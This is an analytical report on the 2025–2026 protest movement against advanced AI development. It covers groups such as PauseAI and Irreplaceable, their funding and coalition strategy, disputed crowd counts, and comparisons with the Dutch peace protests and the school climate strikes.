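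It is unclear whether Extinction Rebellion helped organise that march. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) names it as a joint organiser, while *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) credits only Pull the Plug.

In the United States, two co-founders of the climate campaign 350.org now lead AI groups. Jon Warnow, who also helped organise the People's Climate March, became executive director of Humans in Control on 10 August 2026. Vael Gates founded the group that January and handed it over because Warnow had far more experience running a grassroots organisation. Phil Aroneanu leads Irreplaceable after two decades of work on climate and democracy campaigns, including jobs at the American Civil Liberties Union and Climate United, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026).

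Humans in Control wants a verifiable international agreement that nobody will develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. This is close to PauseAI's demand, but Humans in Control's volunteers also talk about jobs, scams, child safety and data centres. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit teams of their own. The group is starting in states that vote early in presidential primaries, where candidates are still forming their positions and have to take questions from ordinary voters. It hopes that whoever wins in 2028, from either party, will take executive action in early 2029. Its leaders say it is too early to tell whether volunteers will stay and build teams that can run without close supervision.

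Established environmental organisations have taken up AI for different reasons. *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (Low, 2026) draws on eight documents and interviews with nine people at environmental groups and their allies. The groups' reports deal with energy, data centres and the power of large companies, and use the idea of "justice" to link digital and climate campaigns. Many of the groups had no formal position on AI yet. Low asked about AI in relation to energy and climate, so the study can't show how much they worry about extinction. It does show that the climate movement has its own reasons to oppose AI companies, and Aroneanu and Warnow would have to persuade it to add extinction risk to them.

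### A say, a stake and a slowdown

Irreplaceable has gone furthest in combining the causes, under the slogan "a say, a stake, a slowdown". The "say" means letting ordinary Americans decide how and where AI gets used. The "stake" means an economy that works for everyone, not only for AI companies and their executives. The "slowdown" means preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks, which amounts to a ban on those systems.

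Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a task for each year. In 2026 the group wants to recruit people already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI does to children. In 2027 it hopes to bring unions together with consumer, child-safety and climate organisations to agree on what to ask of the federal government. In 2028 supporters would press every politician seeking their votes to endorse the say, the stake and the slowdown. In 2029 they would push a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days, and send hundreds of angry people to the town-hall meetings of members who sided with the industry. The plan aims to have binding rules, including a legal barrier to AI that endangers humanity, in force by 1 January 2030.

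The order of these steps makes sense, because a coalition needs members before it can bargain with candidates. But the partners would agree on a shared agenda only after recruiting people who joined for many different reasons. If Congress then offered them help for displaced workers and protections for children but no limit on superintelligence, most of the coalition might reasonably accept. Rules that arrive in 2030 could also be too late if the danger is as close as Coxon warned.

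After Coxon's resignation, Irreplaceable's demands became more urgent. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* demanded an immediate freeze and invoked the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The group recruited partners for an October walkout, including National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, the young climate activists of the Sunrise Movement, and Food & Water Watch, as well as Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race. These partners gave the campaign for a freeze access to networks that PauseAI had never had. In late September, *Wanted* (2026), an opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams, called for an organised political movement against "the AI oligarchs".

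The alliance leans left. Many of the partners are progressive organisations, and Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, a platform that serves Democratic candidates and progressive causes. Conservatives who fear AI may hesitate to join. Humans in Control describes itself as cross-partisan and PauseAI as non-partisan, but both groups may find those positions harder to maintain the more they work with Irreplaceable.

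### What the groups can afford

Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, but the two figures overlap because the international organisation paid all the British group's costs until mid-2026. PauseAI US raises its own money. In an earlier budget, its salaries came to $260,000 a year, and events and running costs brought the total to just under $300,000.

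These sums are very small for a campaign that wants a global treaty. Persuading a voter by traditional methods costs an estimated $100, so $600,000 would persuade about 6,000 people. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, started with more than $100 million.

PauseAI has struggled to raise enough to cover its spending. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes said its money would run out in October. They asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand quickly and pay for advertising. PauseAI UK had only enough money for about three months at its lowest level of spending, and Miller reported raising about £5,000 after publishing an appeal. PauseAI was still operating on 21 November, when it held a rally. Fournes, who was asking for the money at the time, said he was more than 80%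 confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years.

Campaign groups are short of money and may be tempted to accept any donor, and many people who worry about AI catastrophe work in the industry. Humans in Control takes donations from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. Miller, of PauseAI UK, worries about a donor whose investments give them a reason to want protests against Anthropic but not OpenAI. PauseAI UK's board would have to return a gift if the donor tried to influence strategy.

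### One demand or a broad coalition

PauseAI and Irreplaceable talk about many of the same harms. In 2026 PauseAI ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used fear of unemployment to start conversations about catastrophe. Miller describes job losses and autonomous weapons as stepping stones to the subject of extinction. The groups differ mainly in what supporters sign up to. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that people can join for any reason as long as they support the group's proposed solutions. Irreplaceable's partners each have their own demands, and the slowdown is one demand among several.

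Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that campaigners should not try to build a mass movement. He thinks technical arguments about losing control of AI won't bring large numbers of people out to protest, so organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and technology companies. He expects people who joined for those reasons to outnumber those worried about extinction and gradually take over the agenda.

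Leicht thinks AI safety is especially open to this kind of capture because the right policy keeps changing. A demand for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for a fixed limit on computing power, would already be out of date, but a movement's supporters tend to see a change of demand as betrayal. Progress is also hard to see because nobody can observe the risk of extinction going down, whereas road-safety campaigners can switch from seatbelts to car design and check whether fewer people die. An AI safety movement could therefore cling to an obsolete demand or drift towards whatever was popular, and politicians could then satisfy it with rules that regulate AI without making it safer.

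Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and he attributes this partly to opposition that looked spontaneous. If wealthy donors had visibly organised that opposition, the industry could have dismissed it as fake. Protesters' excesses might also discredit experts who work quietly with officials. Leicht would prefer separate groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. In a later comment, he said he objects to strategically manufacturing popular engagement but considers democratic engagement itself important.

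Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is more hopeful about a broad movement. She told Transformer that climate groups disagree on many things and use different tactics, but hold together because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. Campaigners on AI have no equivalent goal, and Rogers suggests that they meet regularly to look for one. She also thinks many technical experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. A shared goal would only partly answer Leicht's objection, since he doubts that it would last alongside more popular causes.

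De Simone replies that a pause is already popular and that PauseAI's job is to turn that support into action. Da Rui and Fournes add rules against capture. Every national group must adopt the same mission and public positions, and the central organisation can withdraw a group's right to use the PauseAI name. Miller considers the name a safeguard, because a group called PauseAI can't easily stop asking for a pause.

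These rules let PauseAI expel a branch that drifts, but they can't stop a legislature from answering public anger with a weak law. Leicht's own example, however, supports making a single demand. He credits the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union with uniting very different voters behind one policy, and says AI safety has no goal of comparable ambition. An international pause is arguably such a goal. It is also less likely to become outdated than a limit tied to one generation of models, though someone would still have to define which systems it covered.

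Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues, contrary to Leicht, that a broader base may be the only way for people worried about AI safety to get what they want. But Miller has found that most of these people like the idea of a coalition protest until they have to work with groups that don't emphasise existential risk.

Groups can also cooperate on a single text without merging. PauseAI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These groups span a wider political range than Irreplaceable's partners, but signing a declaration requires very little of an organisation.

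### Data-centre campaigns as a test

Local campaigns over water, power and electricity bills had blocked or delayed dozens of American data centre projects by the spring of 2026, months before Coxon's warning. Leicht was right that worries related to the extinction argument but easier to act on would attract far more people. But these campaigns did not need AI safety groups to build them. AI was becoming a populist issue anyway, and safety groups would have had less say in it if they had taken his advice to stay away.

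The data-centre campaigns also benefit from having a clear demand that a local council can grant. That supports PauseAI's preference for simplicity, but supporters of a global pause may have to wait years for a victory, while opponents of a data centre can win in a few months.

Some organisers hope to bring the two together. At Climate Week in New York in September 2026, Aroneanu spoke at an event on AI, climate and work. The next day's programme included the launch of a data-centre policy toolkit, a panel on fighting data centres and a protest at a gas plant under the slogan "Unplug AI". PauseAI and Pull the Plug had marched together in London in February 2026, on the same weekend as data-centre protests around Britain. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who had come because of present harms came to the demand for a pause on their own in the discussion afterwards. Transformer's reporter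 found a wider range of opinion, including a musician who wanted the authorities to license legitimate uses of AI. Fournes told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", which is easier to agree on than a treaty.

People who join for other reasons don't necessarily change their priorities. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. When data centres come up, the Australian group tries to stick to the facts and bring the discussion back to extinction. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, expects an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to fill up with passionate but badly informed people, and cites arguments over data centres' water use as an example.

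Da Rui and Fournes also don't want PauseAI to look like a group of rebels. They say parts of the industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents. But if PauseAI keeps its distance from these local groups, it could lose some of the industry's best-organised opponents as allies.

The interests of local residents and PauseAI overlap most when they dispute the total amount of computing power. A national limit on new data centres could slow the development of more capable AI and also protect local water and power supplies. If a company moves its project to the next county, or pays for its own power station, the first town's residents may get everything they asked for, but the risk that worries PauseAI is unchanged.

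## How many people protest, and why so few of the worried do

Campaigners for a global pause have to convince governments that many people support them, but so far their crowds have been small. The largest reported protest against the race to build more powerful AI drew about 1,000 people. Two months earlier, 73% of American adults had told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

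### Counting the crowds

Only two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, Joseph Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised protests that PauseAI and its allies had planned in seven places across six countries in October 2023. Earlier protests had been small, so the record was easy to break. By early 2025, no PauseAI protest in Britain had reached 50 people.

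The best-documented march took place in London on 28 February 2026, but even its counts differ widely. PauseAI (2026), which organised it with Pull the Plug and other groups, announced more than 300 marchers. Transformer also gave a peak estimate of 300, but reported that Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including a public discussion afterwards. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* repeated the organisers' figure of up to 500, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". The figures of 300 and 500 are compatible, since the total for a day can exceed the number present at its peak. "Thousands" is almost certainly wrong. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a first-time protester's account, guesses 300 and gives an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500.

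Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco on 21 March. *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026) reported nearly 200 protesters, but *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported only "dozens" outside Anthropic, the first stop. The group marched again on 11 July, and *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) put that crowd in the "low hundreds".

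PauseAI's rally on 21 November was the largest protest and is the least documented. Mills reports that around 1,000 people attended what PauseAI described as its biggest rally yet, but doesn't say where it was or who counted them. Two weeks later, hundreds of people joined Pull the Plug's march in London, as Camilla Royle reported in the newspaper *Socialist Worker*. On the same day, several hundred people gathered in Stockholm to demand a pause in AI development, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the news service Omni.

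| Date and place | Organisers | Reported size | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Brussels | PauseAI | A handful | Danger from advanced AI |
| 2023, London | PauseAI UK | Miller, in Foot: two | Danger from advanced AI |
| Summer 2025, London | PauseAI | Transformer: a few dozen | Danger from advanced AI |
| 28 February 2026, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | PauseAI: over 300. Pull the Plug: 500 over the day. Transformer: 300 at peak | Mixed |
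| 21 March 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Dada: nearly 200. Campbell: dozens | A conditional pause |
| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Sloan, a marcher: low hundreds | A conditional pause |
| 21 November 2026, place not reported | PauseAI | Mills: around 1,000, origin of the count unclear | A pause |
| 5 December 2026, London | Pull the Plug | Royle: hundreds | Data centres, jobs and big technology companies |
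| 5 December 2026, Stockholm | PauseAI Sweden | Techkoll: several hundred | Loss of control |

The list covers only marches and rallies, so it leaves out the national walkout of October 2026. It also leaves out two PauseAI protests in mid-September, in Berlin and at Downing Street, for which nobody seems to have published a count. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the Downing Street protest directly to Hubinger's warning.

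None of the larger crowds came only because of extinction risk. PauseAI's own events come closest to that, but even in Stockholm, where the invitation warned of an irreversible loss of control, a 19-year-old organiser talked to a reporter about how AI would transform working life. The San Francisco marchers had a single demand, that the head of every major AI company commit to a pause if all the others credibly did the same. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* estimates that roughly half the placards in London in February carried PauseAI's messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's. Most of the speeches there were about the power of technology companies. Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* calls that march the largest ever protest focused exclusively on the risks of AI. That is fair if the risks include copyright infringement and data centres' water use, but it would be misleading to count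 all 300 people as protesting over extinction risk.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

After the February march, Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling about every seven months, growth he called "(very) roughly exponential". When a reader challenged the figure, he said people should take only the upward trend seriously, not the specific number. The number still matters because in one of Miller's two routes to influence, protests keep doubling until a disaster brings a million people to Westminster.

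If a crowd doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/7) after *m* months. Starting from 300 people at the end of February 2026, it would reach about 730 by the end of November. The reported 1,000 is well above that, so at first sight the rule seems to pass its first test, though it slightly underestimates growth.

The starting figure is doubtful, though. Miller thinks PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought roughly equal numbers in February, which would make PauseAI's share about 150. Another marcher looked at the online sign-ups and guessed that Pull the Plug brought three times as many people as PauseAI, which would make PauseAI's share about 75. From these figures, the rule predicts about 370 or 180 people in November, and the rally was much larger than either. From Pull the Plug's figure of 500, the rule predicts about 1,200, which is more than the rally drew.

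The doubling time changes just as much with the choice of events. Attendance grew from about 40 people in summer 2025 to 300 eight months later, a doubling time of under three months. From 300 to 1,000 the doubling time is about five months, and from 500 to 1,000 it is nearly nine. All of these estimates assume that the November rally was comparable to the London marches, but it may have been held in another country.

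With so few events, anything unusual about one of them can change the estimate. Miller says turnout always depends heavily on how much work goes into organising, and blames a disappointing protest in February 2025 on being too busy to prepare. A year later he said in a press release that every protest was bigger than the last. The November rally followed the most widely read AI warning in history. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days of it, and Miller said that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". With only one count from before a shock and one from after, nobody can tell a single jump from steady exponential growth.

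Even if the rule held, protests wouldn't reach a million marchers until autumn 2032. Growing from 1,000 to a million takes about ten doublings, or 70 months at seven months each. A five-month doubling time would move that date to early 2031, and a nine-month one to 2034. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long, which is partly why Miller's scenario also depends on a disaster. A reader of his post put the chance of that scenario at about 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance that the doubling continues by 10% for a suitable disaster and 10% for a government response. Miller replied that a disaster was more likely, perhaps 30%, and that a government would be much more likely to respond after one.

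Miller expects growth because people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about AI, and every advance convinces a few more. He pictures these differences as a bell curve. If evidence accumulated steadily, the number of worried people on such a curve would grow quickly at first and then by a smaller proportion each month, so a constant doubling time would require evidence to accumulate faster and faster. Also, if 73% of Americans are already concerned about survival, that number can't double even once. To grow a thousandfold, protests would have to draw out far more of the people who are already worried.

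### How 74% became 4%

The Dutch campaign against cruise missiles shows at what stage worried people drop out before protesting. On 29 October 1983, about 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague, in a country of some 14 million. Klandermans and Oegema interviewed residents of a town near Amsterdam before and after the demonstration, and divided the process of taking part into four steps. A person had to sympathise with the cause, be within reach of recruiters, become willing to go, and then actually go.

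Out of every 100 residents, 74 sympathised. Posters, leaflets, news or acquaintances had reached 59 of them, but only 10 were willing to go to the protest, and 4 went. The sample was small, so 4% is only a handful of people, but national turnout was also just under 4% of the population, so the town was probably not unusual.

The peace movement lost most of its potential marchers among people who agreed with it and knew about the demonstration but decided not to give up a Saturday for it. The movement had local groups all over the country, many of them linked to churches, and it reached four in five of its sympathisers. Five in six of the people it reached did not want to go, and more than half of those who did want to go stayed at home.

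Nobody has followed a town's residents through an AI protest in the same way, so any comparison is rough. Quinnipiac found that 30% of American adults, or about 80 million people, think companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can check its safety. If they marched at the same rate as the Dutch sympathisers, more than four million would turn out. The gap between four million and a few hundred is far too large for reluctance alone to explain, so most of these 80 million people have probably never heard of a march they could join.

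Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives some evidence about the third step, willingness, because it asks people to commit to joining a march on Washington. At one point in 2026, a little over 1,000 had done so. A supporter who was urging people in AI safety to sign thought this was fewer than the number who work in the field. If those who committed dropped out at the Dutch rate, about 400 would turn up. The real figure could be higher, since people who sign a pledge are presumably keener than people who tell an interviewer that they might go. It could also be lower, since so few people in Battiston and colleagues' petition experiment kept their promise to sign.

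The sign-ups to PauseAI UK in September 2026 suggest that willingness to march is a problem too. At most 5% of the mailing list attended the November rally, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, that the rally took place in Britain, and that everyone there came from the list. The people on the list had already heard of the campaign and given it a way to contact them. Joining a mailing list in a week of frightening headlines takes much less commitment than marching, so a longer list won't automatically produce a big crowd.

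### Why the worried stay at home

Free-riding is the classic explanation. Benjamin Schmidt, a German activist profiled in Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), describes something like it in his own past. As a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, he assumed that superintelligence was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, others would take care of it. Working with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, changed his mind and made the danger seem close. He gave up his doctorate to campaign, without needing the kind of private reward that Olson thought participants needed. This suggests that he had stayed out earlier more because he thought there was plenty of time than because he was willing to leave the work to others.

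People inside the industry have more to lose by marching. *You should come to The AI Protest*, an appeal posted before the July march in San Francisco, was written partly for employees of the companies on the route and addresses their worries about careers, photographs and looking like hypocrites. It notes that California law gives some protection to employees' political activity, but that the risk isn't zero. If everybody stays at home to protect their own standing, it argues, "no one is left to say in public what they believe in private". It suggests that employees agree to come only if enough colleagues do. Ten people from one company are harder to single out than one, and each knows the effort won't be wasted.

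For everyone else, the lack of a local network is probably a bigger obstacle. The rally in Berlin in September 2026 was one of the first of its kind in Germany, so until then most worried Germans had no such event to join. Opponents of data centres start with neighbours who already know each other. Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon to Pull the Plug's December march because of a data centre planned near the small town of Great Torrington. One of them told Royle that hundreds of people had joined public meetings there, about as many as PauseAI had ever gathered in London by the spring of 2026. Some AI campaigners are trying to recruit through existing networks. In Pittsburgh, a new coalition that wants a treaty between the United States and China has recruited two unions with about 1,000 members each.

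The Devon campaigners also had a concrete local grievance. One of them, a farmer and councillor, talked about the summer's drought and the water the data centre would need. Superintelligence has no victims yet, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to protest. That must make recruiting harder, but it can't be decisive, because the half a million people in The Hague were protesting against a nuclear war that had not happened. They did have a particular decision to oppose, on missiles that would arrive in their own country. Local grievances don't guarantee a crowd either. Virginia has more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world, but a march against them on the state capital in early 2026 drew 200 people, according to Platformer.

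Many people may doubt that protesting would achieve anything, as some of the Dutch sympathisers who stayed at home did. A clear demand seems to help. Sloan marched in July because the organisers had "an actual objective" that "could conceivably be met", and wouldn't have joined a march about AI being bad in general. But the doubt is partly reasonable. *You should come to The AI Protest* recommends *Twitter and Tear Gas*, in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that online tools let movements assemble huge marches quickly without building the organisation that kept older movements going. A government can wait for a crowd like that to go home. No pollster has asked people who fear extinction from AI whether they think marching would help, so we don't know how many stay away because of this doubt.

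Some of the people most convinced of the danger dislike the protests. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* is by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants companies to stop trying to make language models smarter. The writer enjoyed walking with people who agreed, and approved of the chant "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" But they are otherwise optimistic about AI, and they disliked a speech against nuclear power, complaints about monopolies and a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement. Another marcher tried to start a chant about extinction at the front, which caught on a little, but the writer never heard it. The writer felt they had supported a general left-wing protest against big technology companies, and said they might go to another PauseAI march but probably not one held jointly with a group they disliked.

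One commenter on the account thought this was inevitable because protest is "a leftist medium", while others pointed to the conservative Tea Party and France's yellow vests as counterexamples. The discomfort does not always last. Someone who had been reluctant to attend PauseAI UK's earlier protests, fearing an angry and extreme crowd, wrote that they had met thoughtful people there and were glad they went. All of these people write on forums about AI risk, so they are a poor guide to how a worried nurse or truck driver would react, who may not object to a speech about monopolies.

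A PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was aimed at the public, journalists and politicians, and that sharing it with other groups had increased the numbers without weakening the message much. The claim about numbers is hard to dispute, since PauseAI alone might have brought only 75 to 150 people that day. It is less clear whether a broad march would still attract more people than a narrow one. The November rally, which PauseAI called to demand a pause, reportedly drew more than three times the February crowd, but it came after Coxon's resignation, when PauseAI had tens of thousands of new supporters to invite.

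## Young activists, from the school strikes to the AI walkouts

The school strikes for the climate grew from one girl to more than a million people in seven months. PauseAI took three and a half years to grow from a handful of protesters to a rally of about 1,000. In October 2026 a group led partly by former climate organisers tried to start a wave of student protests against AI, but drew far smaller crowds than the school strikes had.

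### From one pupil to millions

Greta Thunberg was 15 when she sat down outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018 with a sign reading "School strike for the climate" in Swedish. She missed school every day until the general election three weeks later, and every Friday after that. On 15 March 2019, organisers counted well over a million strikers around the world. A crowd growing at a steady rate would have to double about every ten days to go from one person to a million in that time. Miller estimated a doubling time of seven months for PauseAI UK's protests.

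The strike was easy to copy. A pupil in Sydney or Berlin needed only a cardboard sign and a willingness to miss school on a Friday, and anyone who heard about one strike too late could join the next. Because missing school broke the rules, headteachers, parents and ministers had to decide how to respond, and each quarrel over truancy gave reporters another story. The strikers could also explain their moral claim in one sentence: adults were ignoring what scientists had told them, and people too young to vote would live longest with the results.

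Thunberg also had help. The idea of a school strike came from a Swedish climate activist, who had in mind the walkouts American students held after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, earlier that year. A climate entrepreneur publicised her protest on its first day. She spoke at the UN climate conference that December and at Davos in January, which gave the world's press one person to focus on in covering the story. By September 2019, established organisations such as 350.org and Greenpeace were using their staff and mailing lists to support the strikes.

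For the week of 20 to 27 September 2019, organisers reported 7.6 million strikers. They added up figures from local organisers at thousands of events, so anyone who went on both Fridays could be counted twice. Official estimates, where they existed, were much lower. In New York the city estimated 60,000 and organisers 250,000, while in Berlin the police estimated 100,000 and organisers 270,000. If organisers everywhere exaggerated by a similar factor, the true total was two or three million, which would still make it one of the largest protests in history. The figure of more than ten million that also circulates comes from the movement's own statistics for all its strikes and presumably includes many people several times.

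### How much was Thunberg's doing

AI campaigners may need a figure like Greta Thunberg, but the best-known evidence is a correlation from climate activism. *The Greta Thunberg Effect* (Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues, 2021) used a November 2019 survey of 1,303 American adults, who rated how familiar they were with Thunberg and how likely they were to take each of 13 actions against global warming if someone they liked and respected asked them to. Those more familiar with Thunberg said they were more likely to act. They were also more confident that people like them, working together, could influence governments and companies, and this confidence statistically accounted for part of the link between familiarity and willingness to act.

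CTV News reported in *Yes, there really is a Greta Thunberg effect, new research reveals* that the link was about as strong among older people as among the young, though it may have been stronger among liberals than conservatives.

None of this shows that Thunberg caused anyone to act. People who already care about the climate read more about it, so they are more likely to have heard of her. Sabherwal and colleagues accounted for how strongly each person supported climate activists in general, and the link remained. But if two people support activists equally and only one follows the news every day and goes to meetings, that person will probably know more about Thunberg and be readier to act. The survey also measured everything at once, so it can't show whether confidence came before the intention to act or after it. In The Conversation's *Greta Thunberg effect*, the researchers acknowledged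 that they couldn't be sure the effect was Thunberg's own.

They also measured intentions, and people in Battiston and colleagues' petition experiment rarely acted on theirs. So even a real effect on intentions might have produced few extra marchers.

Uysal, Acar and Vestergren (2025), in *The Making of a Movement (Together)*, asked 108 activists in Britain, Turkey and Sweden what they thought of Thunberg's leadership. The trait they cited most often was her determination and self-sacrifice, including the schooling she had missed. Some disliked how much she dominated the public story, or doubted that a middle-class white European could represent everyone. Uysal and colleagues argue that earlier research turned the "Great Man" account of history into a "Great Girl" one. In their view, activists followed Thunberg because she acted as they thought a climate activist should, and she kept her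 influence only as long as she did so. The answers fit this account, but the researchers found their participants through social media and personal contacts, two years after the strikes began, and no study can test what would have happened in 2019 without her.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that a visible young campaigner could help a cause by making success look possible. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, one Australian said they felt hopeful that progress was possible when they saw young people like Thunberg campaign. Hardly anyone who warns about AI has had that effect so far.

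### After 2019

The strikes depended on open schools and legal gatherings, and the Covid pandemic ended both in March 2020. Activists moved their Friday protests online, where missing a lesson no longer worked as a protest and reporters had little to film.

The pandemic can't explain the whole decline, because the crowds stayed smaller after it. In Germany, where the movement was strongest, organisers claimed 1.4 million strikers in September 2019, 620,000 just before the federal election of September 2021, and 75,000 in September 2024. By then the strikes that shocked headteachers in 2019 were familiar, and the war in Ukraine and rising energy bills competed for attention, much as Downs's cycle would suggest. A school movement also loses members as they grow up, and someone who was 16 at the first big strikes was an adult by the time large crowds could gather again.

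Meanwhile activists argued over what to do next. In Sweden, as Uysal and colleagues describe, some groups turned to blocking roads while Fridays for Future kept to lawful protest. Thunberg's own school strike ended when she left school in 2023. Relying on one famous person also exposed the movement to disputes over her other views. Her statements on the war in Gaza that autumn divided it, and its German branch publicly distanced itself from her.

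### Encode and the campus groups

The best-established youth organisation working on AI is older than any of the groups now marching against the technology. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, now called Encode, in 2020, when she was 15. She wanted to defeat Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with assessments of the risk of releasing each defendant, often made by algorithm. Voters rejected the measure that November, but Encode can't take much of the credit because the bail industry spent millions of dollars opposing it.

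Encode later moved from biased algorithms to the dangers of the most advanced models. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Encode also sponsored a milder successor, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it in 2025. Encode helped pass that law without large street protests, relying mainly on the inside strategy, with lobbyists and allied organisations, so its record is little evidence of whether students would turn out in large numbers.

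Students who do protest have mostly opposed uses of AI on their own campuses. On 23 April 2026, students across the California State University system demonstrated against renewing a contract for ChatGPT Edu, the university version of OpenAI's chatbot. The contract had cost nearly $17 million. According to The Orion's *CSU-wide protest against OpenAI comes to Chico State* (2026), the students objected to the cost, the environmental damage and what OpenAI does with its money. ThePrint's *Northeastern, Columbia and more* (2026) describes protests about AI in grading, lesson planning, graduation ceremonies and surveillance.

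At Bard College in New York State, students protested against an event promoting generative AI, and some are reluctant to do assignments that involve it. In *Adding Nuance to Student AI Refusal* (2026), a talk by AI and the Liberal Arts, the speakers said they were "both heartened and concerned", because they thought the students had only a limited understanding of what they were refusing.

Parents and teachers have joined in. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026) describes how about 50 people rallied outside Google's offices in New York on 11 November 2026, with similar rallies the same day in Chicago, Boulder and elsewhere. The New York protesters wanted a moratorium on AI in the city's schools and were angry that Google would disable its search engine for schools that switched off its AI features. Like opponents of data centres, these campaigners are asking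 for something a local authority can grant. New York City had already banned pupils up to eighth grade, the year when most turn 14, from using generative AI.

People can support any of these campaigns without believing that AI could cause extinction. Many students who do believe it join university AI safety clubs, which mostly run courses and help members get research jobs, some at the companies that others want to protest against.

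### The walkout of 20 October 2026

Irreplaceable, the coalition that hopes to win a federal limit on dangerous AI by 2030, tried to bring these students together in a National Walkout to Freeze AI. Its partners, which already had young supporters, included the Sunrise Movement, Voters of Tomorrow, the Campus Climate Network and Gen-Z for Change, a network of social media creators that began in 2020 as TikTok for Biden. Students and other residents were to leave class or work on a Tuesday afternoon to demand a freeze.

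The rallies took place at many sites but drew small crowds. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies across 50 American cities and campuses but only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at SUNY Purchase, a state university campus north of New York City. Dozens also came to the rally at the Massachusetts State House in Boston, which should have been one of the strongest sites. Organisers had expected students from MIT, Harvard, Tufts and at least four other institutions, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

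Nobody seems to have published a national turnout figure. *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (Athol Daily News, 2026) reports the organisers' claim of more than 45 walkouts in 31 states. If each drew between 25 and 50 people, about 1,100 to 2,300 took part. That is a guess from three local reports, and it could be too high if reporters went to the bigger rallies, or too low if a large campus went unreported. It would mean that more people joined the walkout than PauseAI's rally a month later, though they were too scattered for any single crowd to look impressive.

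American students still walk out of school in protest. On 28 January 2026, more than half the pupils at a high school in San Jose, California, left their lessons to protest against ICE, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. A 17-year-old led them to a nearby shop where agents had been targeting people, according to Waging Nonviolence's *How high school students are organizing walkouts against ICE* (2026). Campus Safety Magazine's *Thousands of Students Stage Walkouts to Protest ICE* reports that hundreds walked out of a single school in Georgia. Sunrise Movement claims in *Sunrise Hubs organize the largest student walkouts of Trump Presidency* that more than a thousand students on four campuses in Washington, DC, protested against the deployment of the National Guard there. Sunrise was also a partner in the AI walkout, so a lack of experienced organisers is unlikely to be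 the main reason for its low turnout.

Lack of time probably contributed. Irreplaceable had launched only in August. With a week to go, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), an invitation to a workshop at MIT, still included a request for help organising the walkout. On 16 October, four days before the walkout, Irreplaceable listed 22 sites, including Johns Hopkins and the University of Michigan, with the note "Details coming soon", so students could not yet look up where to go.

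The bigger difference is probably the grievance. ICE agents had been near the San Jose pupils' school, looking for people the pupils might know. Pupils who walk out of school also take a visible risk, as the climate strikers did, whereas a university student's absence from a lecture may go unnoticed.

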